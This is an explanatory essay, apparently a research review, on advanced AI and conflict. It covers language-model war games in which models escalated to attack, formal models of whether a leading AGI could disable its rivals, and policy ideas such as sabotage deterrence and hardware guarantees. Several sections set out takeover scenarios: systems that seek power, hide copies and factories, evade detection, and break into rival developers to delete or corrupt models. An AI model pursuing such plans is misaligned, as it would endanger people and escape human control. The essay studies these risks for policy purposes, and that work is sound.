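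This result supports Waltz's view that more powers create more uncertainty, but the game does not test other scholars' reasons for expecting many powers to restrain one another. An attack in this game has no particular target, and the players cannot form alliances, defend a victim or trade. They also cannot balance against an aggressor, because the first attack ends the game. Chupilkin tested messages only with two players, so his results do not show whether talking would have offset the effect of a third player. Going from two players to three also reveals little about a world with ten powers.

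Telling the players when the game would end had a larger effect than adding a third player. In the last round, no player has future cooperation to protect, so each expects an attack. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Sonnet never attacked in the ordinary two-player game, but all 20 of its games with a known end finished in war. Payne's deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour in a similar way. Rivera and colleagues also told their models how long the simulation would last. Real states seldom know when a relationship will end, so games with a fixed end probably exaggerate the danger.

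None of Chupilkin's versions made one player stronger than another. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) did vary power, in a game where four models draw on a shared resource for twelve rounds. Some versions let certain players move earlier or gave them the right to take more. Models that cooperated as equals no longer did so reliably when power was unequal. This gives some support to parity, but the players could not fight, form coalitions or punish anyone. Hua and colleagues varied military strength in a war game and found almost no effect, so the evidence on equality is limited and mixed.

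### Models and human players

Giving human players the same game helps show whether the models' aggression comes from the game or from the models. Payne summarises a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the US and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

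The contrast may predate language models. Rivera and colleagues cite research by John Emery, who found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. He suggested that people hold back partly because they feel how serious the decision is, even in a game. If so, a model's past restraint in conversation would be a poor guide to how it plays, since nothing in the game makes it feel that seriousness.

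The role a model is given can also determine much of its behaviour. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland and found that "Denmark" tended to return favours while "Russia" acted as a spoiler. It warns that these traits belong to a model given a particular role description, not to the real countries. Experiments of this kind therefore cannot predict how Denmark would act.

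This sensitivity is a practical problem, however, for a government that consults a model in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues expect military users to give their systems goals and historical background, much as the experimenters did. An official who describes the enemy as a rising challenger, or sets a deadline for a decision, could unintentionally push the advice towards war. If officials on the other side did the same, each government would receive more aggressive advice and see the other's behaviour as proof that the advice was right.

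## Arguments about a world with many advanced AI systems

The language models in these war games stood in for governments for a few turns at a time. Most theorists who write about a world of many AI systems have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people, or superintelligence, which far surpasses them at nearly all of it. A few researchers think AGI already exists and many more expect it within a decade, but nobody has seen several such systems compete. The arguments therefore rest on simple models, and much of the disagreement is about whether a leader could attack before its rivals had protected themselves.

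The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with many advanced AI systems than with one. They assume that each artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes plans, seeks power and can improve itself. Suppose that one new AGI in ten is aligned, meaning its goals are compatible with human interests. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity has a one in ten chance of a good outcome. If 50 systems survive, about five should be aligned, and the chance of having no aligned system is only 0.5 per cent. People might also keep some influence by joining a coalition of systems, as small states do in diplomacy.

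The 0.5 per cent figure holds only if each system's alignment is independent of the others'. Developers use similar training methods, and some reportedly train their models on a rival's answers, so the same fault could appear in all 50. Five friendly systems might also be unable to protect anyone while the other 45 fought. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems, and that a gamble on one system might be safer if such wars were likely enough.

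### The lag-attack-defence model

How many systems would survive is a separate question, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model to answer it. The first AGI prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, while the second prepares a defence that would permanently protect it. Each needs the same time T to develop before it can start preparing. If the second system appears L months after the first, the attack is ready at T + A and the defence at L + T + D, where A and D are the preparation times. T cancels out, so one system prevails if

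A < L + D

If the rival is four months behind the leader and needs one month to build a defence, it is safe five months after the leader starts preparing an attack. The attack therefore succeeds if it takes three months to prepare, but not if it takes six.

| Lag (months) | Time to defend | Time to attack | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | One |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | Two |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Two |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | One |

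The leader's head start lets it win even when attack and defence take equally long. A close race protects the rival only if the rival can also defend itself quickly.

Because T cancels out, the model also implies that the speed of AI development does not affect how many systems survive. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped this debate, thought the pattern of development did matter. In his example, one project has a six-month lead. Its AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader's AI gets there in month 12, before the rival's AI starts driving most of its own improvement in month 15. Bostrom's argument depends on how much stronger the leader has become, which the basic model leaves out by counting only who is ready first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein grant that the pattern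 of development would matter if relative strength affected the odds of success.

Nobody knows the real values of the attack time (A), the closest rival's lag behind the leader (L) or the defence time (D). In one example, an observer who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days should put the chance of a single survivor at 92 per cent or more. If the lag is instead about 15 days, the attack takes about 30 and the defence about three, the chance falls to roughly 0.3 per cent. The lags of four to eight months that testers measured for open-weight models in 2026 do not establish L, because the leader's closest rival may be another closed developer only weeks behind.

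The model predicts how many actors survive but not how much they fight. Two survivors might trade with each other, or they might spend decades in a war that neither can win. The model also favours the defender by assuming that a defence, once finished, lasts forever. Real software changes constantly, and each change can introduce a new flaw.

### Reasons for a leader to hold back

A leader that could attack may still decide that the gamble is a bad one. Let w, n and f be the values it puts on winning, on leaving its rival alone and on attacking without success. It attacks when its chance of winning is greater than

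(n − f) / (w − f)

If an attacker values victory at 1 and leaving the rival alone at 0.6, the chance of success it needs to justify attacking depends on how bad failure would be. It needs a 20 per cent chance if failure would still leave it with 0.5, but a 60 per cent chance if sanctions or retaliation would reduce that 0.5 to zero.

A system that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to be cautious. If it is behind, its attack works only when the attack time plus its lag is less than the time needed for defence, which is impossible with a four-month lag and a one-month defence. It is also more likely to become a target, so time spent on its own defence is more valuable.

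Additional rivals also discourage an attack, because a would-be conqueror has to beat all of them. With an independent 80 per cent chance of beating each one, it would have a 33 per cent chance of beating five and an 11 per cent chance of beating ten. But ten systems running the same open-weight model could share a flaw, and one attack might then disable them all.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend heavier penalties for failed attacks and more uncertainty among AI systems about who is ahead. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with Fearon's point about private information. Uncertainty may deter a cautious leader, but it may also leave two systems each convinced that it is stronger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are less sure about encouraging more AGI projects, which would shorten the lag but make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems at all.

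One model assumes that AI systems never negotiate. The assumption is based on Fearon's commitment problem, since a leading system could accept a concession and attack anyway, and the concession would have made it stronger. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same theory to conflict between AI and people. He expects misunderstandings to be especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems' inner workings are hard to interpret, and AI and humans analyse information differently. Two AI systems with different designs could misunderstand each other for some of the same reasons.

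### Whether the first attacker would win

A more pessimistic argument starts from AI that works as its developers intended. A system that follows its owner's instructions is probably easier to build than one that cares about everybody, and most owners would prefer it. The first AGI would then serve its owners without preventing others from building their own. To prevent that, it would have to sabotage every rival project and watch the world for new ones, which its owners might not dare to try because it might start a nuclear war. AGIs that can improve themselves would therefore spread to more and more owners, until one owner told its system to hide, gather strength and take over.

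On one view, a world with many advanced AI systems is a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if all held back, but a successful attack would leave nobody able to punish it, so each player fears that another will attack first. An attacker might build factories underground or in space, where rivals could not watch them, and strike as soon as it had a new weapon. The advantage would go to whoever was willing to accept the most destruction. A handful of governments might restrain one another for a while, as the nine nuclear states have, but a growing number of AI owners could not do so indefinitely.

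Critics of the argument object that if the first attack wins, the first AGI could have stopped all the others, and the technology would never have spread. Defenders reply that an attack may be possible but so bloody that responsible owners keep postponing it, until a less scrupulous owner goes ahead. Critics also doubt that many technologies favour the attacker so heavily. Engineered diseases might, but an attacker's advantage in biology does not carry over to every other kind of conflict.

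Attackers, like defenders, often have to succeed every time. After the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it told her that it had only to be lucky once, while she would have to be lucky always. Security specialists have pointed out that an intruder in a computer network can be in her position, because the intruder has to escape notice at every step and the defender needs to notice only one. If an operation has 20 steps and each carries an independent 5 per cent risk of detection, the chance of being detected at least once is 64 per cent.

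An attack is a poor choice if detection is likely, the punishment is heavy and the gain is small. Suppose success is worth 10 to the attacker, and detection means failure and a loss of 40. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 20 per cent. Large operations tend to leave more traces, and any of the people involved may reveal them. States can also punish one another without a world government, for example by cutting off trade.

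Pessimists reply that deterrence assumes the victim survives, knows who attacked it and can watch every place an attack could come from. A superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody had thought to look for, keep copies of itself out of reach and ignore any retaliation that could not destroy it. It would also not need human accomplices, who might reveal its plans. Detection and punishment might restrain human-level AI, but AI might not stay at that level for long.

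The claim that an attacker could secretly build new weapons and destroy all its rivals can't be tested yet, because nobody can describe the weapons. It is strongest as an objection to deterrence by punishment, since an attacker that expects to destroy all its rivals has little reason to fear retaliation. It is weaker as an objection to detection, because the rivals would also use advanced AI to search for hidden factories, and any factory needs energy and materials.

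### What would let one system pull ahead

A lag between competitors matters more when capability grows faster, and AI that improves itself could make capability grow very fast. If capability doubled every half-month, a four-month lead would make the leader 256 times as capable as its closest rival. Many systems are therefore more likely to keep competing if each round of improvement takes about as long as the lag between competitors.

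Several features of current AI suggest that it would improve gradually. Training a new frontier model can take months, and each further gain in performance tends to require a much larger increase in resources. Even a very capable AI's progress would be limited by how quickly chips and power stations could be built. But an AI might learn new skills without full retraining, or improve the software around the model, and either would shorten the time between improvements.

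The leader would then have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. Winning elections or cornering markets takes years, which is too long for a lead of a few months. The fastest method would probably be to break into rival developers' computers and delete their models or quietly corrupt their training. The balance between cyber attack and defence is therefore especially important while the leader is ahead.

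Without such a blow, the leader might still grow faster than everyone else, because its greater computing power earns money to buy more. Human organisations become harder to manage as they grow, but copies of one AI might cooperate much more easily. The leader's rivals could still combine against it if they recognised the danger and acted in time. A leader 1.5 times as strong as each of three rivals is weaker than any two of them together.

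*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* predicts that a period of rapidly shifting power will be brief and will end with one dominant power, several powers or a catastrophe. It argues that two groups are unlikely to hold a decisive advantage one after the other, because the first would use it to keep its position.

Defences that protect a multipolar order by stopping a hostile AI from disabling its rivals will also stop a friendly AI from disabling hostile ones. Even if most systems began as aligned, their share of power could shrink over time, because a system that spent all its resources on growth would outgrow one that spent some on human welfare.

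### When more investment helps the defender

Advanced AI would increase the effort available to both attackers and defenders, so the time each needs could change. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when both sides invest more in the same proportion. In their cyber model, a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random and a defender finds D, with neither number greater than N. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, and on average it will have

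A × (N − D) / N

of these. They also model an invasion. In the version shown here, the front has ten points, and each point has room for at most one unit of troops from each side. An attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through at a point. The defender spreads its troops evenly because it does not know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates.

| Effort by each side | Usable flaws, out of 10 | Troops that break through |
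|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, equal growth in the two sides' effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When effort is low, the defence has many gaps, and extra effort lets the attacker exploit more of them. As effort increases further, the defender closes almost all the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern could also apply to defence against drone swarms, but probably not to missile defence.

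If AI makes software flaws easier to find, attackers and defenders both move down the table, but nobody knows which row they are starting from. Their models might also find the same flaws, which would favour the defenders. However, defenders win in the long run only if they repair the flaws they find and find them faster than programmers create new ones.

Many organisations cannot meet those conditions. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) contrasts organisations that trail in security with technology companies that will pay for the most advanced defences. For defenders who cannot prevent every break-in, the best investment may be a faster response, as *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds when attacks are very cheap. In one case, putting all additional investment into response reduced the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10 in the model's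 units, and the expected time that an attacker controlled the system fell from 0.79 to 0.30.

Having better AI models may not be enough to defend against biological attacks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. It adds that if AI in some field approaches a limit, the leaders will no longer have better models to defend with, and safety will depend on whether the technology favours defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

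*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions the value of asking whether attackers or defenders are ahead, since the aim should be to strengthen defence either way. That is sensible advice for a security agency, but a government deciding whether to let a capability spread still needs to know which side the spread would help more.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a technology should spread freely if it favours defence, but should be restricted if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. The paper would restrict AI that can design pathogens, because a virus can multiply faster than researchers develop a treatment. It would also restrict AI that can attack critical infrastructure, because operators of power and water systems may leave known flaws unfixed for years if they cannot interrupt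 the service or the software's developer has gone out of business.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track uranium, to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states. Developers would protect their models' parameters from theft and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. The plan's weakness is that algorithms keep improving, so a given capability needs less hardware each year. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that controls can delay the spread of a capability but seldom stop it, and that societies should use the delay to prepare.

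The great powers would have advanced AI even if it were not widely available, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. A state that tries to dominate through AI endangers the others whether or not it keeps control of its system. Its rivals can respond with covert cyberattacks that damage the training of its models or, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

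The greatest worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is AI research that runs without people. The paper describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A state that saw a rival start such a process would have little time to react.

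Threats of this kind could themselves cause a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of them to know what is going on. They also argue that the alternatives are worse. A voluntary pause would be hard to verify, and a secret American project to build superintelligence first would be visible to satellites and would invite an attack.

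Sabotage has to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the published doubts about whether sabotage would work. Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a determined developer. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government doing so. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act.

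The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. This addresses whether a state would be willing to sabotage a rival's AI more than whether it could. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its computers and spread them out, as Iraq did with its nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The openness that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would reassure rivals, but it would also help them identify targets.

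Smaller powers would get only indirect protection. A state that cannot sabotage a dangerous project in an American or Chinese data centre has to rely on another state to do it, and each capable state may prefer that another take the risk.

### Hardware guarantees and defensive technology

Chips could enforce restraint without any threat of attack. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each advanced chip would contain a secure processor that checks whether a computation follows rules the chip's owner has accepted, and a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. States could use these chips to limit the size of training runs, or to prevent any one state from getting far ahead of the others.

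Rules enforced by AI hardware would address the commitment problem directly, because a government could promise not to seek dominance and the hardware would prevent it from breaking that promise. A sabotage threat instead requires rivals to notice a violation, agree on what it means and dare to respond. But the hardware system would have to cover chips already in use and resist attacks by the world's best-funded intelligence agencies. Whoever could change the rules would also have great power over everyone else. Improved algorithms might eventually let a state build dangerous systems on older or smaller hardware that the rules do not cover.

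Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a simpler version in January 2025 as a fallback. Large AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week, so that the world could slow AI down in an emergency. His main proposal, from *My techno-optimism* (2023), is "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for "defensive" and "decentralised". Societies would speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over others, rather than slow all technology or concentrate it in the hands of trusted groups. His examples include cleaner indoor air and vaccines to protect against pandemics, and more secure software to protect against hackers.

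Buterin argues that free and self-governing societies have done best where defence was easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland. In the 2023 essay he worried that a balance among many AI systems would be unstable, because his work on Ethereum had shown him how hard it is to keep a system decentralised. He sees better defence as a way to make that balance less fragile.

The main objection is that "defensive" is not a fixed property of a device. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* gives the example of missile defences, which can be highly destabilising because a state that can intercept retaliation may feel freer to attack. It argues that peace comes from statecraft rather than inventions, but makes a partial exception for AI and especially biotechnology, where some defensive work looks very promising. Cleaner air is a good example because it protects people from a pathogen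 without helping anyone build one. Software that finds flaws is harder to classify because attackers can use it too.

A small improvement in defence might make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. States do worst in between, where they need large arsenals to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. If AI strongly favours attackers, modest progress in defence could therefore move states into this middle range before further progress moves them out. This argument assumes that wars are small when attack has the advantage, which would not be true of a war fought with engineered diseases.

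### Uncertain shifts in power

All these proposals require governments to judge how strong their rivals are, and AI makes that difficult. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, and that tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same models and draw opposite conclusions about who would win a war. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military networks. Both could then go to war expecting to win.

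Fear of a sudden shift adds to the danger even if the shift never comes, because a government that believes it may soon lose its deterrent could act quickly in a crisis. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden missile submarines or make missile defence nearly perfect, which would remove the protection that Waltz expected from a small surviving arsenal. Fearon doubts this. In a 2025 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, he argues that countermeasures would defeat such systems and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race would also raise the stakes in a dispute over the island that could already lead to war.

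The title of one paper on the race to build advanced AI lists three risks. The race could lead to war, the country that starts it may lose, and nobody may keep control of the result. Control is at risk because racing developers have less time for safety work and more reason to loosen restrictions. If many groups can build a dangerous system, the least cautious of them may decide what happens to everyone. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

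Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could prompt it to start. They recommend cooperation on safety research, or publishing the results even without cooperation, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War by sharing information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a method for keeping AI under control may also make it more useful to its owner, so a government that thinks it is in a race may hesitate to share it.
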